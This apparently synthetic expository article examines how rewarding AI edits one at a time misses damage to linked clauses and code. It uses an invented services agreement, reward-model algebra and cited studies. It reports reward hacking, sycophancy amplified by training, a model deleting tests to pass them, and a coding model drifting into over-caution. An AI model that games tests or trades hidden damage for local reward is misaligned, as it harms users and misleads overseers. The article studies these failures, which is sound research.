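# Feedback on single edits and the damage it misses in long contracts and codebases

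## Long documents as connected parts, and how feedback trains a model to edit them

Feedback on single edits is a way of training and grading AI systems that revise long documents. An *edit* is one change to a document or to a codebase (all the files that make up a piece of software), from a replaced word to a patch across several files. A person or another model scores one edit at a time, often without reading much of the rest of the contract or program. But the parts of a long document depend on one another, so an edit can improve the sentence it touches and spoil a clause forty pages away. A *link* is a dependency between two parts, where a change to one can make the other wrong.

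### What holds a contract together

Defined terms connect many parts of a contract. Morgan Lewis' *Back to Basics* (2024), a law firm's primer, describes a defined term as a word or phrase, often capitalised, that has the meaning the agreement gives it. If a contract defines "Losses" on page 2, the term has that meaning on page 60 too, even if it differs from ordinary English. A one-line definition can govern dozens of clauses that don't repeat it.

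A cross-reference is a pointer from one clause or section to another, such as "subject to clause 9.4". *A Constraint-Driven System for Contract Assembly* describes software that builds contracts from stock sections and turns each cross-reference into a rule that a contract including the referring section should also include the section it refers to. *ContraVis* (2026), a tool for reviewing contradictions in contracts, draws cross-references as arrows. It searches the text for phrases like "Section 3.2" and links each to the paragraph with that number.

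Human drafters break these links too. Contracts Finder's *Specimen Limitation of Contractor's Liability Clause*, a template for UK defence contracts, makes one cap on liability subject to clause 1.2.5 and another subject to clause 1.3.3, but neither clause exists. The numbering also jumps from 1.2.2 to 1.2.4, so somebody probably deleted sub-clauses without removing the references to them.

Clauses in that template also limit each other, so readers can only answer some questions by reading several together. Suppose a buyer wants to recover the cost of management time that a supplier's mistake wasted. Clause 1.7 excludes indirect losses, but clause 1.8 still lets the buyer recover wasted management time. Clause 1.4 then caps the total, and clauses 1.1 and 1.2 list the liabilities exempt from the cap.

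Other links are not stated in the text. *The Representation of Legal Contracts* distinguishes textual dependency, such as a cross-reference, from dependency that is "semantic" or "pragmatic". For instance, a low price may reflect a low cap on liability that the price clause doesn't mention. One provision can also serve several purposes. *Modelling Contractual Arguments* describes a provision that defines a term, sets out duties and lays down a procedure. Someone who edits it with one purpose in mind can easily disrupt another.

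The purpose of the deal also connects the parts of a contract, and courts take that purpose seriously. In the UK Supreme Court's *Wood v. Capita Insurance Services Limited* (2017), Lord Hodge wrote that a court must read the contract as a whole, check each suggested reading against the other provisions and consider its commercial consequences. He also acknowledged that negotiators of complex contracts often fail to produce a coherent text, because their aims conflict, their drafting habits differ or a deadline forces a compromise.

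### A services agreement and three edits

An invented services agreement between a supplier and a customer makes the problem concrete. Five of its clauses matter.

| Clause | Text |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | "Losses" means direct losses. |
| 9.2 | Subject to clause 9.4, the Supplier's total liability shall not exceed £1 million. |
| 9.3 | The Customer shall give the Supplier written notice of any claim within 30 days. |
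| 9.4 | Exceptions: fraud; death caused by negligence. |
| 14.3 | The Supplier shall indemnify the Customer for Losses that arise from the Supplier's breach. |

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss. Direct losses follow naturally from a breach, such as the cost of repairing corrupted records. The customer's failure to win an unrelated contract a month later would usually count as an indirect loss. Clause 9.4 is a list that takes effect only because clause 9.2 refers to it. Such exceptions are common. Under Belfast City Council's *Contract Terms and Conditions for Goods and Services* (2026), for example, neither side may limit its liability for fraud or for death caused by its negligence.

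**Edit A** rewrites the definition in 1.1 as "all losses, costs and expenses". The indemnity in clause 14.3 takes its scope from 1.1, so the supplier must now cover indirect losses as well, up to the cap, even though the indemnity's own wording is unchanged. Compared only with the old definition, the new one looks fuller and more careful. A customer's lawyer might want this change, but it is damage if the instruction was to tidy the definitions.

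**Edit B** inserts a new clause 9.3, for example on insurance. The old 9.3, the notice clause, becomes 9.4, and the old 9.4, which contains the exceptions, becomes 9.5. Clause 9.2 still reads "subject to clause 9.4", so it now refers to the notice clause instead of the exceptions, and on a literal reading the cap covers fraud. This happens even if the new clause is flawless. The reference also satisfies the rule that every cited section must be present, because the contract still has a clause 9.4, so the error is harder to spot than the dead references in the defence template.

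English law would preserve part of the list, since a business cannot use a contract to limit its liability for death caused by negligence, and a court that read the whole agreement might well fix the rest. But litigation is a slow way to correct a number. *Wood v Capita*, a dispute over the meaning of one indemnity clause, began in February 2013. The Court of Appeal disagreed with the first judge's reading, and the UK Supreme Court settled the point in March 2017. It attributed the disagreement to imprecise drafting that had left the meaning "avoidably opaque".

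**Edit C** changes "Losses" to "damages" in 14.3, for readability. This would be harmless in most kinds of writing, where authors vary their words to keep the prose interesting, but Georgetown Law's *Tips for Achieving Clarity in Contract Drafting* (2018) says that a contract drafter should put consistency ahead of avoiding repetition. The agreement doesn't define "damages". Lawyers usually use the word to mean money that a court awards, so the supplier could argue that the indemnity no longer covers a claim the customer settled out of court. The customer could argue that the indemnity is no longer limited to direct losses. Adams Drafting's *A Manual of Style for Contract Drafting* (2017) warns that differences in wording can affect meaning unexpectedly, and here it is hard to say which party gained.

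Real contracts contain similar puzzles. Clause 3.2.14 of the *CCS General Terms*, from the UK government's Crown Commercial Service, protects the buyer from liability for capitalized "Losses". The next sentence makes the supplier indemnify the buyer for lowercase "losses". The clause does not show whether the drafter intended a difference.

### The counterparts in code

A function is a named piece of a program that other pieces can run by calling its name, so a function call is roughly like a cross-reference in a contract. Types, which fix what sort of value a name may hold (a number, a date, a customer record), work somewhat like defined terms. Programmers also share assumptions that they may never write down, such as that every price is in pence. Unlike contracts, code has tests, which are small programs that run the code and check the result. A contract isn't tested until the parties have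 a dispute.

An editor who changes a module (a unit of code) needs to know which other modules might break, a question raised in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. Finding them requires following the "uses" relation backwards, from the changed module to the modules that use it, and then to the modules that use those. This is difficult because, as the slides note, a module can depend on another that its own text never names, when the program makes the connection only as it runs. The University of Washington course notes *COUPLING and COHESION* add that the more connections two modules have, the more a reader must know about one to understand the other.

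An edit to code can cause the same kind of damage as the three contract edits. Suppose a function looks up a customer by number and has always returned an empty value when no such customer exists. A model changes it to raise an error, which stops the program unless the calling code handles it. In another file, the code that prints invoices calls this function, checks for the empty value and prints "unknown customer". After the edit, the error halts the invoice run before the program reaches that check. Many programmers would call the change to the function an improvement, since an empty value can go unnoticed. The edited function also reads well, and it passes its own tests if they cover only customers who exist.

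### How a score becomes training

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it tries. The score is called the *reward*, and training tries to make it larger. The model in training is called the *policy*, meaning a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random. It gets more reward for heating a cold room and for leaving a warm one alone, and over many rounds it learns to do both. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, such as a contract with an instruction to improve clause 14.3, and the action is the complete response. The whole response usually receives a single reward.

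A *judge* is the person or model that produces that number. Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers often train a *reward model* to stand in for them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its main title with Lambert's book, set out the standard recipe. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the choices:

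$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it. Each score depends only on $x$ and $y$, so if these contain just a single clause before and after the edit, the rest of the contract cannot affect the score.

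Next the policy writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights (the numbers inside the model that determine its output) so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Suppose the policy, when somebody asks it to improve clause 14.3, writes "damages" one time in ten, and the judge prefers this to yet another "Losses". After some training it might do so one time in eight, and later one time in three. Developers commonly restrain the process by subtracting a penalty:

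$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two models' probabilities have drifted apart, and $\tau$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Liu and colleagues warn that without the penalty, the policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. The penalty slows such drift, but it does not measure whether clause 9.2 still points to the right place.

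A general-purpose language model can provide the score in place of human raters. This costs less but, as Calvin University's *Training Pipeline* notes, passes on the rater's biases. For code, developers can run tests and reward the policy when they pass. The same course notes describe the classic failure, in which a model rewarded for passing tests may delete them.

### Using a score to train and using it to measure

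Any of these scores can also be used only to measure a model. For example, an evaluator might run a finished model on 500 editing tasks, average the scores and publish the result. If the judge overlooks edit B, the published score is too high and a law firm may buy the wrong product, but the model does not change. In training, the scores change the model, so the same oversight can affect every contract the model edits afterwards.

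Lambert calls the general hazard over-optimisation, in which the training reward keeps rising while the quality that people care about peaks and then declines. This differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised editing model could score just as well on contracts it had not been trained on, but its score would no longer reflect how good those contracts were.

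A judge who overlooks damage trains a model towards it only when the damaging version of an edit scores higher. Suppose one version of edit B also corrects the pointer in clause 9.2 and another leaves it alone. If both get the same score, training favours neither. But a judge who dislikes repetition might well score edit C higher than a version that does no damage.

### Three claims to keep apart

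People who worry about feedback on single edits are usually making three claims at once, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The signal does not register the damage. To check this, a researcher can give the judge two versions of an edit, identical except for a broken link elsewhere, and compare the scores.
2. Models do the damage. Here the researcher has to count broken links in documents that models have actually edited.
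3. Training on the signal increases the damage. This takes two copies of one model, trained alike except for the reward, and a count of the broken links each leaves behind.

Any of these can be true without the next. A judge who reads only clause 14.3 will miss what edit C does to the indemnity, even if no model ever proposes edit C. A model can break cross-references because it loses track of a long file, even if it was never rewarded for single edits. And unlike the thermostat, a policy starts from a model that has already learned a great deal from existing text, possibly including the habit of checking where a definition leads. That habit might survive training on a score that doesn't reward it. Only comparing two trained copies can settle whether it does, and that test is the most expensive and the one researchers have run least.

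## Why scoring edits one at a time misses damage between parts

A little algebra shows that if a judge reads only the edited clause, the score misses damage elsewhere. It also helps show when this omission is harmless and when training makes it worse.

Suppose a document $D$ consists of parts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, such as clauses or functions. Its quality is the worth of each part plus the fit of each linked pair:

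$$Q(D) = \sum_i u_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} c_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $u_i$ is the value of part $i$ read by itself, and $c_{ij}$ is how well parts $i$ and $j$ fit together. Pairs without a link contribute nothing. In the services agreement, the $u$ for clause 14.3 covers, for example, whether the sentence is clear. The $c$ for clauses 1.1 and 14.3 covers whether the definition gives the indemnity the scope the parties agreed on.

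Decision theorists use formulas of this kind for preferences that don't split into separate scores. A diner's choice of wine depends on the main course, so one score for the wine and another for the food can't represent that preference. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) gives the general form, which adds up terms over groups of any size, while the formula above allows only groups of one or two. The general form goes back to work by Fishburn in 1967 and by Bacchus and Grove in 1995.

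The definition of $Q$ doesn't determine how to divide the credit between parts and their links. Moving three points from a clause's own score to one of its links would leave $Q$ unchanged. So let $u_i$ be the score a competent judge would give part $i$ on its own, and let the $c$ terms account for the rest of $Q$.

### The term that a local reward omits

Now an edit replaces $x_i$ with $x_i'$. Every term that does not contain part $i$ is the same before and after, so it cancels:

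$$\Delta Q = \underbrace{u_i(x_i') - u_i(x_i)}_{\text{local reward}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} \big[c_{ij}(x_i', x_j) - c_{ij}(x_i, x_j)\big]}_{\text{omitted}}$$

A *local reward*, which a judge computes from the edit and little of what surrounds it, includes only the first term and omits the sum. That sum has one entry for every link that involves the edited part, so the potential error is largest for definitions and for functions that many other functions call.

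Edit A was meant to tidy the definition of "Losses" but widened it. Suppose the new definition, judged alone, is worth one point more than the old one. The indemnity in clause 14.3 depends on it, and suppose another clause, not in the table, obliges the supplier to insure against Losses. Each clause now fits the definition two points worse, because the supplier has promised more than it priced and must buy wider cover. The local reward is +1, but the true change is 1 − 2 − 2 = −3. Edit B renumbers several clauses at once, so the omitted sum runs over every link with an end in any of them.

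A more capable judge would not solve this problem if it saw the same text. Two agreements could have an identical clause 1.1, but one uses "Losses" in an indemnity and the other never uses the term again. Edit A damages only the first, but a judge that sees only clause 1.1 must score the edit the same in both. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) proves a general version: a decision-maker can guarantee a valid action only if one action is valid in every situation that looks the same to it. Heng also tested this on a language model, which had to determine the current value of a setting that three teams kept changing and reverting. The model solved all 40 tasks when it could see the last change. When that change was hidden, it solved 12 to 17, compared with about 13 expected from guessing, and extra reasoning, voting and reviewer roles made no significant difference. When one sentence stating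 the missing fact was added, the model solved all 40 again.

A judge who knows that definitions usually matter could still mark down every rewrite of a definition. That might be right on average, but it would also penalize harmless rewrites.

### From indifference to active pressure

Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a score that is wrong by a constant still ranks outputs correctly. If every possible rewrite of clause 1.1 did the same four points of damage elsewhere, the best one would still get the highest local reward. Training pushes towards damage only when more damaging edits score higher.

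Suppose a model makes two kinds of edit. Cautious edits gain 0.5 points and break nothing. Bold edits gain 1 point but have a 30% chance of doing 4 points of damage elsewhere, so their average value is 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. The local reward is higher for bold edits, 1 to 0.5, because it leaves out that damage.

One common way to use a score is *best-of-n*, where the model writes $n$ candidates and the system keeps the one with the highest score. If the model starts out making half its edits bold, the winner is bold unless all $n$ candidates happen to be cautious:

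| Candidates | Bold winners | Average local reward | Average true change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.88 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.97 | −0.16 |
| 8 | 99.6% | 1.00 | −0.20 |

Choosing between just two candidates is enough to turn an average gain into a small loss.

Training has a similar effect. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) start from the objective described earlier, reward minus a penalty for drift. The ideal solution multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation (one divided by the penalty weight $\tau$). The odds of a bold edit over a cautious one therefore grow by a factor of $e^{0.5\beta}$. If both start out equally likely, bold edits make up 73% of the total at $\beta = 2$ and 88% at $\beta = 4$. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*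 (2026) derives the same exponential form for an idealised learning rule that takes many small steps, so longer training has the same effect as a larger $\beta$.

Shapira and colleagues also prove what decides the direction. Let $g$ be 1 if a response has some unwanted property, such as a broken link, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{start}}\big(g, e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}$$

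The covariance on the right is positive when, among the starting model's own responses, those with the property tend to score higher. In that case, training makes the property more common. If the covariance is negative, training makes it rarer. In the example, 15% of edits do damage at the start, and the rate climbs towards 30% as bold edits replace the others.

Their experiments concern sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with a user's mistake. For each question, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. Best-of-n made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. The same algebra applies to broken links, but the experiments did not test whether edits that break links score higher.

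Training can reinforce a trait that the reward doesn't target. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer. When the suggestions were right in 50% of the training questions, one of three runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. At both 75% and 90%, two of three runs did. At 10% and 25%, the effect stayed near zero. Following the suggestion had been rewarded often enough to become a habit, and rewriting freely could become one in an editing model for the same reason.

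### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

A *proxy reward* is a measurable stand-in for what people want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines *reward hacking* as behaviour that maximises the proxy while degrading or bypassing the real objective. It attributes the problem to compressing a complex goal into a narrow signal. Wahi distinguishes requirements that an evaluator misjudges from those it leaves out. A reward that scores edits one at a time leaves out the links between parts.

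Skalse and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. Their theorem, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates, shows that on a sufficiently rich set of policies, a useful proxy is unhackable only if it is equivalent to the true reward. A local reward that ignores real links between parts is not equivalent, so on such a set some change of policy must raise the local reward while lowering the true one. But the theorem doesn't show that training will find that change, and for any finite set of policies there is some unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward.

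Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) use a looser test, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes. They consider only proxies that correlate with true quality in the starting model's behaviour, and call one hackable if optimising it leaves true quality below where it began. The bold and cautious edits alone don't meet this test, because the edits with the higher local score have the lower true value from the start. But real models also botch some edits. If 10% of the starting edits lose a point both locally and overall, and the rest are split evenly between bold and cautious, the local reward does correlate with true quality, because it gives the botched edits low scores.

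Light training on this mix raises the average true change from 0.035 to about 0.06 at $\beta = 0.5$, mainly because botched edits become rarer. With more training, bold edits replace cautious ones and the average falls to −0.12 at $\beta = 4$, while the local reward rises throughout. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that under best-of-n and similar methods, true quality can change direction at most once. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A team that checked its editing model only early in training, while quality was still improving, could easily miss a later decline.

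This argument assumes that local gain and damage increase together, and there are reasons to expect that they often do. A larger rewrite has more chances to impress a judge, but it also affects more links between parts, and checking those links takes effort that earns no local reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system whose objective omits some of the things people value, when all of those things compete for limited resources. If the optimisation converges, the omitted things end up at their minimum. The paper's example is a recommender system that optimises advertising revenue and engagement, eventually at the expense of content diversity and community well-being.

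That result is too strong for many edits. In edit B, correcting the pointer in clause 9.2 takes nothing away from the new clause. The two tasks compete mostly for the model's effort, which Wang and Huang (2026) study in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They adapt a 1991 model by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. When effort is limited and has diminishing returns, the qualities that an evaluator doesn't score never get more effort than they should, and typically get less. Wang and Huang also note that the number of possible interactions between tools grows with the square of the number of tools. Likewise, a contract with 60 clauses has 1,770 pairs of clauses that could in principle affect each other, though most probably don't.

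### Small chances over many edits

Even with no pressure at all, small risks build up. If each edit has a 2% chance of breaking a link and the edits are independent, the chance that 50 edits break at least one is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

If pressure from training raised the risk per edit to 4%, the figure would be 87%.

At 2%, 50 edits cause one break on average. If each edit gains half a point and a break loses four, the formula gives 25 − 4 = 21, so the revision counts as a success. A lawyer would probably disagree if the broken link were the one that keeps fraud outside the liability cap. Adding up points assumes that 50 smoother sentences can make up for one broken link in clause 9.2.

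The edits are unlikely to be independent, and this can push the figure either way. If half of all documents carry no risk and the other half carry 4% per edit, the average is still 2%, but only about 44% of documents end up with a break. The figure could also be higher, because *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) finds that models make more mistakes once they can see their own earlier ones. Asking them to check their work did not fully fix this. Hiding most of the history helped, but showing only a fixed window of recent steps suits tasks without long-range dependencies, and most contracts have them. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes a related failure in which agents on long tasks increasingly patch things locally as the work grows more complex, instead of rechecking their assumptions, so early errors survive and later steps build on them.

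### When the blindness does little harm

Many edits don't affect the links between parts. Correcting a spelling mistake in clause 14.3, for example, leaves every $c$ term unchanged, so the local reward equals the true change. Similarly, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, a proxy does no harm if it scores the attributes it includes correctly and the system leaves the others unchanged. They add that it's hard to make a system avoid side effects on a large and unknown set of attributes. Documents are somewhat easier because software can list their defined terms and cross-references, though it can't list links that nobody wrote down.

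Missing the damage also matters less when local gain is unrelated to it. Training for local gain then improves the clauses and leaves the rate of damage roughly unchanged. In a toy simulation by Soubki and colleagues, traits that had no correlation with the rewarded quality stayed about level. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about noisy scores, finding that errors don't cause over-optimisation if they are independent of true value and very rarely huge. It suggests that the over-optimisation in earlier experiments came from errors that did depend on true value. Results can be worse when huge errors are more common, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a case where optimising the proxy drives the expected value of the real goal to zero. But those errors inflate the score. A broken link leaves the local score unchanged however much harm it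 does, so training doesn't favour serious breaks over minor ones.

Finally, a later step may repair the damage. If a reviewer catches 90% of breaks, the 64% above falls to about 10%. But the model doesn't learn from the repairs unless they affect its reward, so its edits could keep getting bolder, leaving the reviewer more breaks to catch each month.

### Would a capable model keep links intact out of habit?

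The theory supports the objection that a model's habit of checking links could outlast training. Shapira and colleagues show that amplification nearly vanishes when the starting model almost never shows the unwanted behavior. If only one edit in a thousand is bold, training at $\beta = 4$ raises that to about seven in a thousand. But this protection fails when $\beta$ is high enough. At $\beta = 14$, about half of the edits would be bold. A strong drift penalty guards against this by keeping $\beta$ low.

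Wang and Huang represent habit with a number, $\lambda$, the degree to which the score drives a model's behaviour in place of goals it has already absorbed. Unscored qualities keep a weight of $1-\lambda$ times their true importance, so at $\lambda = 0.5$ an intact link counts for half of what it should. They also concede that effort spent on unscored qualities can improve scored ones. A model that reads the indemnity before it rewrites "Losses" may well write a better definition, in which case even a local reward would encourage the reading.

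Some evidence suggests that good habits fade when the reward doesn't measure them. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that standard reinforcement training could cut a model's refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80%. Mixing in 10% unanswerable maths problems restored much of the habit, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. *RightDiff* (2026) reports a slower loss in models that compare two responses and pick the better one. When these models were rewarded only for picking correctly, a measure of how well their stated reasons matched the real differences fell steadily over 200 training steps. The reward was about the same as in a version that also scored the reasons.

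Neither experiment involved long documents, and how much a habit lowers the score probably matters a great deal. Refusing to answer earns nothing when only correct answers score, so it is obvious why training would remove this habit. Leaving a defined term alone may not lower an editing model's score at all, or the model may lose half a point every time a judge prefers the bolder version. Much of the objection depends on which is closer to the truth.

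### What pairs leave out

The formula covers only pairs, but some damage involves three or more parts. Suppose one clause allows payment only after acceptance, another allows acceptance only after testing, and a third allows testing only after payment. Any two of these clauses are compatible, but with all three in force, none of the steps can happen first. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, prove that arbitrarily large sets of claims can be contradictory even when every pair is consistent. They also construct a chain of claims in which changing any single claim flips the verdict on the entire set, so the verdict can't be traced to a small group of claims.

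Adding terms for larger groups deals with the payment example, and the work on preferences already allows for such terms. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) describes conditions under which a preference splits into one term for each group of attributes that all interact with one another. Under those conditions, three clauses that all interact share a single term, and splitting it into pairs requires a further assumption. The argument about local rewards holds with or without that assumption, because a judge who sees only part $i$ misses every term that combines it with anything else.

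The overall intent of a deal is harder to score, since it needs a term that covers the whole document. Heng describes three AI agents that shared a limit of 20 command runs and used about three times that many, although no single run was a mistake. Similarly, ten contract edits might each add a sensible reporting duty, consistent with the others, but together require more work from the supplier than the fixed price covers. The tenth duty may make the deal unprofitable, but a judge who scores it alone will find it as reasonable as the first.

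## Feedback that scores one suggestion or one passage

Real judges often know more than the formula accounts for. A programmer who accepts a suggested change may remember the rest of the program, and a rater who compares two summaries may have read the previous chapter. So the damage a signal misses depends on what the judge had seen, what question they answered and how soon they answered it.

### Accept or reject

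The code editor Cursor includes a model called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next change as they type. Programmers accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key or reject it by continuing to type. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company turns these reactions into a reward. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor gets plenty of data without paying raters.

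Their simplified version gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 when the model shows nothing. If $p$ is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion below that. Rewards of $1-t$ and $-t$ would put the threshold at any chosen $t$. GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, apparently had a similar cut-off of 15% in 2022, but it used a separate small model to filter suggestions, while Cursor trains the model that makes them. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and the chance that Tab will jump to another place in the code and suggest more there.

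The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before. If programmers had accepted 30 of 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of 79 from the new one and dismiss about 49 instead of 70. Having fewer suggestions to dismiss makes it easier to concentrate, but these figures don't measure whether the accepted code was any better.

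In the invoice example, a programmer has the customer lookup function on screen, and Tab suggests raising an error instead of returning an empty value. Suppose programmers accept the error 60% of the time and the empty value 50% of the time. The expected rewards are 0.35 and 0.25, so training favours the version that raises an error. The invoice code in the other file affects these numbers only if programmers remember it.

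Some of them would, which makes their signal better than that of a judge who has seen only clause 1.1. But the signal then depends on programmers reading carefully, which they may not do when a suggestion takes one keystroke to accept. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of the model and collect the data for the next training step. If the invoice run happens at the end of the month, it crashes long after the model was rewarded for the suggestion.

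The part of the reward that covers jumps could help. After changing the lookup function, Tab might jump to the invoice code and suggest a matching change, which could earn its own reward. That would encourage the model to follow the links it can find. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain don't report how often this happens.

Programmers also seem to be checking less. In usage data from Cursor, the share of developers who let AI agents commit code (save it to the project's history) without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month, Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. If nobody looked at a change before it was committed, its acceptance doesn't reflect anyone's judgement of even the edited lines.

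### Whether the edit survives

A company can also check later whether users kept an edit. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor extended Tab's method to Composer, a second model that handles larger tasks by reading files, running commands and making edits. Composer learns mainly in simulated coding environments, but Cursor also turns users' responses into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours. In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions, Composer's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

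The post doesn't give the formula for the reward, but part of the reward depends on Composer's edits. At one point Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward. An edit-level reward can encourage either this caution or the bold edits in the earlier example, depending on how it scores a bad edit compared with no edit at all.

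Cursor also uses survival as a measurement. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz define a "Keep Rate", the fraction of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. They use it to compare versions of the harness, the software that supplies the model with files and tools. A language model also reads the user's replies, counting a move to the next feature as a good sign and a pasted stack trace (the list of function calls a program prints when it crashes) as a failure. This second signal can reveal a broken link in a distant file, but only if the crash happens while the user is still talking to the agent.

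Survival has a subtler weakness, because people often repair the code or text that an edit broke and leave the edit itself in place. A programmer who discovers that the invoice run has crashed may change the invoice code to handle the error and keep the change to the lookup function. Likewise, a lawyer who notices the problem with edit B would correct the pointer in clause 9.2 and leave the new clause 9.3 alone. Both edits then get full marks for survival even though they caused the damage.

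Survival is also a slow and noisy measure of quality. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 merged pull requests (accepted sets of changes) in 215 open-source repositories. Developers modified AI agents' lines no sooner than human lines in the same repositories, and with each pull request weighted equally, they changed the agents' surviving lines at 83% of the rate for human ones. A follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), found a ratio of 1.01 over the first 14 days, so the gap took time to appear. In those two weeks, developers modified 9.6% of human lines, 12.0% of lines from the agent Devin and 8.3% of lines from human-supervised assistants.

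About nine in ten lines are still unchanged after two weeks, while Composer typically gets its feedback within an hour. When developers modify agents' code, they are usually not fixing it. Corrections made up 35.6% of the commits that modified agent code and 32.5% of those that modified human code. *Will It Survive?* also found that a file's size and recent changes are better predictors of whether agent code will be modified than the code itself. A reward based on survival would therefore depend partly on whether the agent was working in a file that changes often.

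These figures are mildly reassuring about agents' code in general. But they cover only merged code and count only changes to lines agents wrote, so they would not include the repair to the invoice code either.

### Preferences between passages

Before models could take in a whole novel at once, OpenAI trained one to summarise novels by having people judge it on short pieces. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) split each book into about 200 chunks of around 600 tokens (a token is a short word or part of a longer one). A version of GPT-3 summarised each chunk, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and so on up a tree until one summary of the book remained. At each node, labelers chose the better of two summaries, and a reward model learned to predict their choices.

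The reason was the time labelers needed. A labeler took over 12 hours to read a book and more than an hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as a single node took. In the time it took to judge 100,000 nodes, labelers could have summarised at most 2,000 books.

Labelers compared each summary only with the text the model had been given for that node. Higher up the tree, that text was a set of summaries rather than the part of the book they covered. Training also treated each node as a separate episode and passed no reward between nodes. If a chapter's summary left out a clue that mattered 200 pages later, the reward for that summary did not fall when the final summary made no sense.

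In one of the paper's examples, from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he means for a dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A labeler who saw the same passage could easily have approved that summary. A labeler one level up would see only the summary and would have to mark a chapter summary that repeated the proposal as accurate, so labelers can approve the same error at every level of the tree.

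In practice the labelers sometimes knew more than the model, because they typically judged the opening chunks of a book in one sitting and still remembered the earlier passages.

The team tested the result on 40 popular books from 2020, and two labelers read each book in full. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 and over 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than human-written ones. The whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single level of the tree. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from one level to the next. They add that the summaries often read like a list of events, and suggest that the method could miss a slow build-up of resentment between two characters if each detail is too minor for a chapter summary. The ten reporting duties in the earlier example could be missed for the same reason,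 since none of them looks important alone.

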